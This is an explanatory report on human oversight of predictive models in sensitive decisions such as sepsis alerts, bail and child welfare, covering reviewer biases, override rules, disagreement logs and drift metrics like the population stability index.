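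This trial randomised access to the score, and people made the decision in every case. Like the 0.64 in the meta-analysis, its main result shows that a model can help people, which doesn't prove that human review improves a model. To judge whether people improved on the model, the researchers had to simulate a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. On assumptions that favoured the rule, the teams did about as well as the rule or slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did.

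Still, there are good reasons why a real workflow might go better than a laboratory task. The social workers knew about the current allegation, which was not among the model's inputs. They had trained with examples of when a high score should not lead to an investigation, and they worked in groups. Someone judging hotel reviews on a screen has none of these advantages. The Colorado result is what we would expect from the meta-analysis for experts who have useful information of their own, but it tells us little about reviewers who have only the model's inputs.

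### How reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to stop looking for evidence once the software has given an answer. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment on drug prescribing, errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient (cited in Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*).

Anchoring is a subtler problem. People who see a number first tend to adjust from it, but usually not far enough, so a reviewer may examine a case carefully and still reach a judgment too close to a bad score.

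Time pressure makes both worse. Reviewing 800 alerts a month takes about 133 nursing hours at ten minutes each. If the hospital has only 60 hours, each alert gets four and a half minutes. If dismissing an alert requires a written reason while accepting it takes one click, a rushed nurse will probably take the shortcut and accept it.

A very accurate model creates a different problem, because reviewers find it hard to stay alert when nearly every check confirms the model's output. If one output in 200 is wrong and a reviewer handles 20 a day, she meets an error about once every two working weeks. The Air France pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft were in a similar position.

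Reviewers can also change many recommendations without improving the decisions. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had done in a maths test. Everyone received a recommendation, from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to submit it unchanged and others could adjust it. Those who could adjust it did so 63% of the time, and their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true result by 18.0 percentile points on average instead of 17.4. They adjusted 60% of the worst recommendations and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones.

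These participants did not simply approve the model's recommendations. But they had the same nine facts about each student as the model did and received no feedback, so they had no way to see on the screen which recommendations were far off. The loss in accuracy was small, and an experienced teacher who knew the student might have done much better. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution about any review in which the reviewer has no independent information.

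Experienced professionals don't always follow a model's score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with admissions officers at a selective US university during the 2022 cycle. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores out of ten to 73% of the 19,545 applications. For those applications, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

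This is somewhat reassuring about anchoring. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but even a one-point effect would be substantial, because only about 4% of these applicants got in. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers weighed the scores sensibly or mostly ignored them. If officers ignore the scores, errors in the scores can't mislead them, but there is also little reason to show them the scores.

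### What the rules ask of a reviewer

Green's main criticism is that rules requiring human oversight may do harm if reviewers often can't do what the rules expect of them. The requirement makes an algorithm look safe, so people scrutinise it less even though its faults remain. The agency then gets permission to use a system it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

The evidence from field studies is partial and mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that child-welfare screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues found that screeners' judgement narrowed the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. However, Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more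 likely to depart from a recommended default to impose harsher bail terms on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

So Green is too pessimistic if the claim is that people can never oversee an algorithm. But Green's argument about policy still holds, because the good results depend on conditions that requiring human review doesn't create by itself. Before an organisation counts its own reviewers as a safeguard, it should have to show that they catch errors.

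Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

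The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

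Under either law, a deployer has a weak defence if its reviewers each approve hundreds of outputs a day at a few seconds each. A deployer that relies on its reviewers needs records of what they did.

### Measuring whether the review is real

The override rate, the share of cases in which a person departs from the model's recommendation, is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misinterpret. Two nurses who each dismissed half of the same 800 alerts would have the same override rate, even if they dismissed different alerts.

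| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 400 | 400 |
| False alarms dismissed | 400 | 200 |
| Sepsis cases dismissed | 0 | 200 |
| Override rate | 50% | 50% |

Nurse A is perfect, and nurse B does no better than chance. A high override rate can mean that the model is bad, that the reviewers are careful, or that they distrust software. The Zurich participants changed most of the recommendations and made them worse.

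A low rate of disagreement is just as ambiguous. In Catalonia, officials use a tool called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite research that found that officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners rated high-risk went on to reoffend. They see this as a sign of excessive compliance, which it may be, but the two figures don't prove it. If most prisoners' risk is far below 18%, "high" could be a fair label for someone with an 18% chance, and an official would be right to accept it.

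What matters is how many errors the reviewers correct and how many they introduce. Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

and review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. Take a model that is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers who correct 60% of its errors. They do more good than harm as long as they spoil fewer than about 3.2% of its correct outputs. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit drops to about 0.6%. The better the model, the less room reviewers have for mistakes of their own. This treats all errors as equally bad, so a hospital that fears missed sepsis more than needless examinations should count the two kinds separately.

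To estimate *c* and *s*, the deployer has to compare the model's output, the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome for each case. The most direct test of a reviewer is accuracy on the cases the model got wrong, but this test is slow because a good model makes few errors and some outcomes take months to emerge. For the invented hospital, the test also has to include unflagged patients. Only one in 92 of them has sepsis, so a random sample of 460 would contain about five patients with sepsis.

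A faster method is to plant test cases whose right answer the deployer knows, give some of them a deliberately wrong score, and count how many of the wrong scores reviewers catch. Having more errors to find may also help reviewers stay alert. A hospital should use old records in a training copy of the system, so that no false score reaches a real patient's file. Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

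A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's detection rate. If a nurse catches 15 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. If the whole team catches 150 of 200, the range for the team's rate narrows to roughly 69% to 80%. It makes sense to judge the review process on these figures before judging any one reviewer, particularly since the nurse doesn't control staffing or the design of the screen.

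Review times are useful mainly for identifying cases that reviewers didn't properly examine. Nobody can examine a patient or read a long loan file in eight seconds, so a cluster of very short reviews is strong evidence that no real review took place. A long review is much weaker evidence of careful work, because the reviewer may have been interrupted. The deployer should look at the full distribution of times, by shift and by workload, because a few slow cases can raise the average enough to hide a hundred instant approvals.

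### Recording the expert's judgement first

Having experts record their own judgement before they see the score can limit anchoring. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed three cases and got one wrong. In the case it got wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

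The benefit mostly disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment. Only 43% of them gave the right final verdict, compared with 34% of the other group responding to the same assessment, a difference that could be due to chance. When the assessment was correct, 63% of the people who saw it first then judged both remaining cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided. A second experiment with 260 people confirmed that a wrong assessment distorts the judgements that follow it.

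Recording the expert's judgement before they see the score therefore doesn't protect the final decision by itself. It is more useful as a record, because the deployer can check how often experts change their minds after seeing the score and whether the change is usually for the better. The deployer can also find out how well its experts do alone, a comparison most organisations lack.

How much time it takes to record a judgement before seeing the score depends on how the work is organised. A loan officer or a child-protection team opens every file anyway, so an initial judgement adds perhaps a minute or two. In the invented hospital, the nurse goes to a patient because of an alert, so she already knows that the score is high. Examining all 10,000 patients first would take about 1,667 hours a month instead of 133. The hospital could instead have a nurse examine 200 randomly chosen patients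 a month and record an estimate before she sees any score. This would take about 33 hours. The hospital should not delay an alert to wait for her estimate. The sample would include only about ten patients with sepsis a month, so the hospital would need a year or more of records to compare its nurses with the model.

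## When the model and an expert disagree, whose judgement should prevail?

When a model flags a patient for infection but a nurse examines the patient and finds no sign of it, the hospital must choose which judgement to act on. Always favouring the clinician, or always favouring the model for its higher average accuracy, works poorly because disagreements have several causes, and the party that is right about one kind of case is often wrong about another. Most sensitive workflows would do better with a default action for disputed cases and a short list of reasons for departing from it, which the organisation revises as it learns how past departures turned out.

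### Why the two disagree

The expert should prevail when they know something that bears on the outcome and that the model does not use. For example, a nurse may have seen the patient run in from the car park a minute before someone took his pulse. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a college student who could not walk far because of a medical condition. An adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student went on to get good grades. An early-warning system that uses only administrative records could not have suggested that timetable. If clinicians keep citing the same fact, the provider may be able to add it to the model.

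In other cases the data are wrong. A child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, displayed some incorrect scores after its launch in 2016 because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. Arguing over whose judgement is better is pointless until someone has corrected the inputs and rerun the model. The model owner also needs to know about the fault, since it will have changed scores that nobody disputed.

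The expert can also misjudge an ordinary case. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a study in which bail judges gave too much weight to the current charge. The judges tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A judge who makes this mistake may feel just as sure as one who has noticed something important, so confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Asking the expert for a specific fact or getting a second opinion helps more.

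A model is more likely to be wrong about an unusual patient. Steroids can suppress a fever, for example, so a model trained on few patients who take them may give one of them a low sepsis score even though the doctor suspects sepsis. The doctor should overrule the model and treat the patient. The hospital should also keep a list of patient groups on which nobody has tested the model, so that staff know beforehand when to discount its scores.

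Finally, the model and the expert may be pursuing different goals. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) discusses a sentencing tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but they regularly departed from it. Youth predicts reoffending, but a judge may also see it as a reason for leniency, and more data would not settle that conflict. Judges in Virginia also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, so the freedom to pursue other goals also leaves room for bias. The decision owner should state which goals staff may weigh against the score and separately count departures made for those goals, because the outcome of a case can't show that a goal was mistaken.

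Staff rarely know the cause when a disagreement begins, so it makes sense to check the inputs first, which is usually quick, and then ask whether the expert knows a relevant fact that the model lacks. If not, they can check whether the patient belongs to a group the model wasn't tested on and whether the model predicts what the decision is about. When none of this explains the disagreement, either the model or the expert is probably wrong about an ordinary case, and only the outcome will show which. The organisation needs a rule for those cases before they arise.

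### What a wrong dismissal costs

In the invented hospital, every flagged patient gets a full sepsis work-up, with blood cultures and other tests, unless a clinician examines the patient and dismisses the alert. Suppose clinicians dismiss 200 of the 800 alerts in a month. Of those 200 patients, 170 do not have sepsis and 30 do.

The clinicians' dismissals are right 85% of the time, and the model's alerts only 50%. On accuracy alone, the clinicians should have the last word, but accuracy counts a missed infection and an unnecessary blood test as one error each. The clinicians avoided 170 unnecessary work-ups and missed 30 cases, or about 5.7 avoided work-ups for each missed case. If a missed case does more harm than 5.7 unnecessary work-ups, the hospital would have been better off ignoring all 200 dismissals. A missed sepsis case probably does much more harm than that.

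The same reasoning gives a rule for a single patient. Let *p* be the chance that the patient has sepsis, and let *c* be the cost of a missed case, measured in unnecessary work-ups. Dismissing the alert saves 1 − *p* work-ups on average and costs *pc*, so it is worthwhile only if

*p* < 1/(1 + *c*)

If a missed case of sepsis is as bad as 20 unnecessary work-ups, a clinician should dismiss an alert only when the chance of sepsis is below about 4.8%. The clinicians had some skill, because 62% of the patients whose alerts they accepted had sepsis. But the patients whose alerts they dismissed still had a 15% chance on average, which is three times the department's overall rate and too high for the hospital to do nothing further.

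The value of *c* is partly a moral judgement, so the decision owner has to set it. It can also vary between patients. Missing sepsis in a patient nurses will check every hour is less dangerous than missing it in someone about to go home, so the hospital might accept dismissals more readily for patients staying overnight.

An average over all dismissals can also hide a useful pattern. Suppose that in 120 of the 200 cases the clinician recorded a specific alternative explanation, such as a reaction to a transfusion, and only 4 of those patients had sepsis. In the other 80, the clinician wrote only that the patient looked well, and 26 had sepsis. The dismissals with a specific explanation avoided 29 work-ups for each missed case, while the others avoided about two. A hospital that considers one missed case as bad as 20 work-ups should allow dismissals with a specific explanation and refuse those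 without one, even though the same clinicians made both.

### How well experts override real models

The most discouraging field evidence comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases, overriding 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

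Such overrides are hard to assess for two reasons. First, a judge may override the algorithm just because she prefers to release more people, without disagreeing about who is riskier. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Second, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a given level, so their cases give a good idea of how that whole group would behave after release. The researchers extrapolated from those cases to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided.

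An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues gives the same split. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

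Other aims on the judges' part are unlikely to explain the result, because the law in that city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The judges' working conditions are a better reason for caution. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so the result may not apply to a doctor who has spent ten minutes with a patient.

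It may not apply to every algorithm either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another study of pretrial decisions, in which judges working alone made fewer errors than they would have if they had followed a widely used risk tool's recommendations. In the randomised trial of that tool, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little evidence about when overrides improve decisions. Their review is not systematic and mostly covers US courts.

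The best evidence that experts can resist a model's errors comes from Allegheny County, where a tool gave call workers faulty scores. The workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and the tool scores each report from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the software marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that workers saw for 11,802 reports with the scores that correct inputs would have produced.

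Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of reports the software marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. So the workers noticed many errors, but they were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the very top of the scale.

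The corrected score is only another prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that the workers were right, but the later investigations also suggest that they were. In the 11 to 15 band, the agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. The study was retrospective, and most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so it can't establish what made the workers successful. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect it helped that workers had heard the call, could open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed.

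College advisers also seem to use information that isn't in the administrative data. Schechtman and colleagues analysed 3,507 meetings with 424 students at Georgia State University, from a trial of intensive advising that included an algorithmic risk score. They paired students with nearly identical administrative data and tested whether the advisers' actions still predicted student outcomes. Five of the 20 kinds of action did, and these made up 67% of all the actions advisers took.

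This does not prove that the advisers were right two-thirds of the time. Students who intend to return may be more likely to ask for a timetable, so the advice could predict re-enrolment without causing it. The researchers also matched students mainly on data from when they enrolled, so an adviser who only looked at last term's grades could pass the test. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes alone cannot show that an expert aimed an action well, and they read the advisers' notes for further evidence. The researchers did not have the historical risk scores, so the study doesn't measure how often advisers overrode the algorithm or whether they were right to.

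### Can an organisation tell whose overrides to trust?

The evidence suggests an override helps when the expert has relevant information that the model lacks and weighs that information sensibly. The Allegheny workers had a phone call and a family's full records, whereas the bail judges mostly had a short report. But the better and the weaker judges had the same kind of report, so access to information can't be the whole explanation.

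To examine this, Angelova and colleagues built a model to imitate each group's release decisions, using only the data available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model imitating them, so they were probably using helpful information outside those data. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that whatever else they considered mainly added noise.

Some of that noise was identifiable. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they gave more weight than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and money.

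It is hard to tell from a CV who will override an algorithm well. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict which judges did well, and neither did how often a judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the study covered so few judges that this finding needs confirmation elsewhere.

A track record is more informative. For the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second half, after adjusting for statistical noise, so a judge's skill is fairly stable. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the individual estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well a given judge did.

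The invented hospital would face the same problem. If 20 clinicians share the 200 monthly dismissals equally, each makes 120 a year. A clinician who misses sepsis in 18 of those 120 patients has an observed error rate of 15%, but the true rate could be from about 10% to 23%. For one who misses 6, the range is roughly 2% to 11%. A year of data can distinguish the best clinicians from the worst, but it can't rank the ones in between. The ranges also don't account for differences between clinicians' patients, which matter if one clinician works mostly nights.

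Starting with the reasons for dismissal is therefore better, because the hospital can pool them across all its staff. Individual records are still useful for training. If someone's dismissals turn out to be wrong far more often than their colleagues' over a long period, the hospital could require a second opinion before that person dismisses an alert.

### Choosing the rule

The simplest rule is that the expert decides. The Indiana Supreme Court in 2010 and the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 both accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The rule suits decisions where experts have substantial information of their own, or where the goals include some that the model does not represent. It is a bad choice if nobody has checked whether the experts'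 overrides improve the results.

An organisation can instead treat the model's recommendation as the default and require a reason for any departure. Allegheny County had a similar rule for its highest-scoring reports, where overriding the model required a supervisor's approval. Requiring a reason works best when the organisation has tested the model on its own cases and found it more accurate than the experts on ordinary ones, and when staff can check the reasons. A reason such as "blood transfusion at 14:10" is much easier to check than "patient looks well". A menu of ready-made reasons is risky because busy staff soon learn to pick the quickest option, even if it isn't their real reason.

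A second expert can also settle the dispute. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third radiologist or a panel decides if they disagree. A hospital can adapt this by sending a second clinician only when the first wants to dismiss the model's alert. Ideally, the second clinician examines the patient before learning the first one's opinion. This method needs spare staff and a little time, and it helps only if the two clinicians tend to make different mistakes.

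The table compares these rules for the 200 alerts that clinicians want to dismiss, assuming a second clinician agrees with 140 of the 170 correct dismissals and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The last two columns show the net benefit, measured in unnecessary work-ups, if one missed case is as bad as 3 or 20 of them.

| Rule for dismissing an alert | Work-ups avoided | Sepsis cases missed | Net benefit at 3 | Net benefit at 20 |
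|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may dismiss it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The clinician decides | 170 | 30 | 80 | −430 |
| A second clinician must agree | 140 | 10 | 110 | −60 |
| The clinician must give a specific explanation | 116 | 4 | 104 | 36 |

When a missed case does relatively little harm, using the second clinician gives the best result, not counting the roughly 33 hours a month that 200 extra examinations take. When a missed case does serious harm, only dismissals with a specific explanation are worth allowing. So a rule that suits a hospital could be wrong for a company that uses a model to sort customer complaints, even if their staff are equally skilled.

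Another option is for the software to send uncertain cases to an expert. It might count a case as uncertain when the model's predicted probability is close to 50%, or when several equally accurate models disagree on it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines both ideas with a check on whether small changes to the input alter the output. The software can still send the expert a case that the model got right, which wastes the expert's time, or keep a case that the model got wrong, which lets the error through.

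In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, using several models instead of one substantially reduced the number of errors that got through and only moderately increased the number of hand-overs to the expert. But they acknowledge that several models can give the same wrong answer. Their method also assumes that the expert is always right, and they tested it on datasets, not with working experts.

In the invented hospital, the natural cases to hand over are the 700 patients who score just below the current threshold. Examining them could catch up to 50 of the 100 sepsis cases that the model now misses. The other 50 score too low to count as uncertain, so handing over uncertain cases would not catch them. This rule is useful when the errors cluster near the threshold, which a deployer can check on its past cases before adopting it.

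The remaining rule is to take the safer action until the dispute is settled. The hospital runs the blood tests and keeps the patient under observation until someone senior has decided. This suits urgent work if one action is clearly less harmful or easier to undo. It is harder to apply in child protection, because leaving a child in danger and wrongly removing one both do serious harm. An agency might find a middle course, such as a visit within a day. In a benefits office, the safer action is normally to keep paying until someone has checked the debt, because a poor household can suffer quickly when the money stops.

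For the invented hospital, a combination of rules looks best. The work-up goes ahead by default, and a clinician can stop it by recording a specific explanation that someone else could check. A clinician who disagrees but has no such explanation can ask a senior doctor, and the tests continue in the meantime. None of this should limit a doctor who suspects sepsis in a patient the model has not flagged. No trial appears to have compared these rules in real use, so the hospital should treat its choice as provisional.

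### Deadlines and appeals

A dispute about an urgent case needs a deadline and a named person who can decide it at any hour. The hospital might, for example, give the senior doctor on duty 30 minutes. If nobody has decided by then, the full work-up goes ahead and the patient stays in the department. The clinical director would have to set the actual limit based on how quickly patients deteriorate and how soon a senior doctor can reach them. If disputes often run out of time, the department has too few people who can settle them.

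The default also has drawbacks. Unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects, and every patient who stays for observation occupies a bed. Starting the tests at once while a doctor decides whether to give antibiotics would avoid some of that harm.

People affected by a decision also need a way to challenge it. A patient or relative in an emergency department can't wait for a formal appeal, but they should be able to ask for another clinician to look at the patient. For decisions about credit, benefits or work, the organisation should tell the person which facts mattered and offer a review by someone who did not make the original decision and has the authority to change it. People are often the best source of corrections to their own data, since they know where they live and when they lost a job.

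The timing of an objection matters as much as the right to make one. In the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants appeared by video after the judge had usually decided, and the public defender gave only perfunctory information. By then, a defendant could hardly correct a mistake in the report. An organisation should invite corrections before the decision takes effect whenever the delay would do no harm.

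Successful appeals should also reach the decision owner. In Robodebt, a tribunal set aside individual debts, but the department kept using the same rule for everyone else. If several people win appeals for the same reason, someone has to look for others with the same problem who never appealed.

### Keeping a log of disagreements

A disagreement log records each case where the expert and the model differed. Each entry should contain the score, the model's version, the threshold and the input data as they stood at the time. It should also contain the expert's decision and reason, the time of each step, the final action and, once known, the outcome. The hospital's record system can fill in most of this automatically, so the clinician only has to add the reason. The log should also include patients whom a doctor treated for sepsis without an alert.

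The final diagnosis doesn't always show who was right. A dismissal can be counted as correct when the patient had an infection that nobody recognised, so the clinicians' 85% could be too high. Someone has to read a sample of the full records.

Those readers, or adjudicators, should not know what the model or the clinician concluded. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies by Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), is a good example. Two specialists independently examined 150 slides without seeing the AI's output or the majority view of 11 other pathologists, then settled their differences by discussion. Measured against their verdicts, the AI identified all 109 cancerous slides, while the panel of 11 missed two. Of the 41 benign slides, the AI correctly classified 38 and the panel 39.

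Some of the researchers on the study work for the AI's developer, which makes the blinding more valuable. But the two specialists did not use the extra laboratory stains that can help with borderline slides, so their consensus is expert opinion and may sometimes be wrong. A hospital should likewise let its adjudicators answer "can't tell" and should count how often they do.

The sample has to include cases where the model and the clinician agreed. After the clinicians dismiss 200 alerts, 600 remain, and 230 of those patients do not have sepsis. The model and the clinician are both wrong in those 230 cases, and a log of disagreements would contain none of them. It would also omit most of the 100 patients with sepsis whom the model never flagged. Including agreements also stops the adjudicators from assuming that somebody must have made a mistake.

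The hospital could review 100 records a month: 50 dismissed alerts, 25 accepted alerts and 25 patients without an alert. Most of the patients without an alert should come from the known missed cases, because a random selection would contain almost no sepsis. With two adjudicators each spending ten minutes per record, the work would take about 33 hours a month. A small hospital could review fewer records or do the review every quarter. Because the sample over-represents some groups, the hospital must weight the results before calculating any overall rate.

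The findings should go to people who can act on them. Clinicians should learn how their dismissed patients fared and which reasons for overriding the model have proved reliable. The model owner and the provider need the cases with wrong inputs and the types of patient on which the model often fails. Conflicts over goals should go to the decision owner, who can change the policy. Developers shouldn't simply retrain the model on the experts' overrides. If most overrides are mistakes, as they were among the bail judges, the new model would learn to repeat them.

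Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable all along, could make the adjudication unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list it among the biases that experiments have found in jurors and professional judges. Suppose a clinician dismisses alerts only for patients with a 4% chance of sepsis. If missing a case is as bad as doing 20 work-ups, each dismissal is reasonable, yet one in 25 of those patients will have sepsis, and dismissing their alerts will look careless afterwards. Adjudicators should therefore first see only the information available at the time, and record whether dismissing the alert was reasonable. They can then learn the outcome and try to explain what went wrong.

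Staff may also start agreeing with the model to protect themselves, especially if only a dismissal can lead to a review. This is not inevitable, since the Allegheny workers closed about a third of the reports that the software marked as mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval. A hospital can reduce the risk by reviewing accepted alerts too and by keeping the log separate from disciplinary proceedings, except in cases of serious misconduct. It should also track dismissals once the log begins. If they fall from 200 a month to 60 while just as many flagged patients turn out not to have sepsis, clinicians are probably ordering tests they consider pointless.

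## Which measurements show whether the model still works?

A disagreement log helps explain individual cases, but it doesn't show whether the model as a whole is getting worse. That requires someone to take the same measurements every week or month and compare them with the validation figures. More than one measurement is needed, because a model can rank patients as well as ever while its probabilities are far too low, or do well on average while missing most of the cases in one group.

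Metrics fall into layers that follow a case from the data feed to the effect on the patient. Those closest to the data are ready within hours but reveal little about accuracy, and it can take weeks to measure what the hospital cares about. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found none that covered a whole system in use. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. Anyone choosing metrics therefore has to rely largely on arithmetic and a few field studies.

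### The data feed

Many failures begin before the model has calculated anything, so the cheapest check is whether its inputs arrive, and arrive in time:

missing rate = predictions made without a value for the field ÷ all predictions

delay = time at which the model can read the value − time at which staff took the measurement

Both figures are available the same day because neither needs a diagnosis. The hospital should calculate them separately for each field. If the model uses 50 inputs and the feed for one of them fails completely, the average missing rate rises by only two percentage points. Averages also hide slow results. If one blood test in ten starts taking four hours, the typical delay hardly changes, but the model scores those patients without the result.

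Neither figure detects wrong values that arrive on time. Simple rules catch some of these errors. For example, a rule can reject a body temperature of 98 in a field that should be in degrees Celsius. Such rules usually miss a change in what a field means, because the values still look plausible.

### Inputs and scores

The hospital can also check whether its patients and their scores still resemble those from validation. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, distinguish three kinds of drift by what has changed. Let *X* be the inputs, *Ŷ* the model's output and *Y* the outcome:

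- *Feature drift* is a change in P(*X*), for example when a hospital starts to treat more elderly patients.
- *Prediction drift* is a change in P(*Ŷ*), such as a rise in the share of high scores.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the inputs. One example is the change in the link between fever and bacterial sepsis that Finlayson and colleagues blamed on the pandemic.

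Concept drift usually makes a model less accurate, but nobody can observe it directly without outcomes.

The population stability index (PSI) is a common summary of feature or prediction drift. The hospital divides the scores into bands and works out the share of patients in each band at validation, *e*, and now, *a*. Then

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose the low, middle and high bands held 70%, 20% and 10% of patients at validation and hold 60%, 25% and 15% this month. The bands contribute about 0.015, 0.011 and 0.020 to the index, which is about 0.047.

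By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, but these cut-offs can mislead. In the example, the high band has grown from 1,000 patients a month to 1,500, which could overwhelm the nurses, yet the index is less than half the 0.1 cut-off. The index also depends on the choice of bands. Merging the low and middle bands would halve it to about 0.023, although no patient's score would change.

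The index also depends on the number of patients. When the reference group is very large, chance alone produces an average index of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of patients. With ten bands, that is 0.09 for 100 patients and 0.0009 for 10,000. A hospital would do better to calculate the index for past months when the model worked well, and to track the share of patients above the threshold separately.

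Even a real shift may be harmless. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shop whose website suddenly records fewer visits from younger customers. If an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers explains the change, the shop doesn't need to respond. A competitor's sale might require retraining the model, and a change in the data format would require a repair. The index would be the same in each case, so investigators need to know what else happened that week.

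Adjusting for the mix of patients removes some false alarms. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested this with two commercial AI tools that read chest X-rays. They estimated from age and sex how often each tool should report a given finding, then tracked the evidence over time for whether the odds of reporting it had doubled or halved. Because the outputs were mostly stable and the researchers simulated live use with old X-rays, the test suggests that such monitoring can run in a hospital, but not that it catches dangerous faults. Some of the researchers work for the monitoring platform's vendor.

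The platform used in the study kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. At one of the two hospital trusts, the researchers extracted the data too late and could not report on the model's inputs or outputs there. A hospital should keep the inputs and scores at least until it knows the outcomes and has finished analysing them.

### Ranking and errors at the threshold

When the diagnoses are in, the hospital can measure accuracy itself. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have sepsis above those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the C-statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half:

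AUROC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

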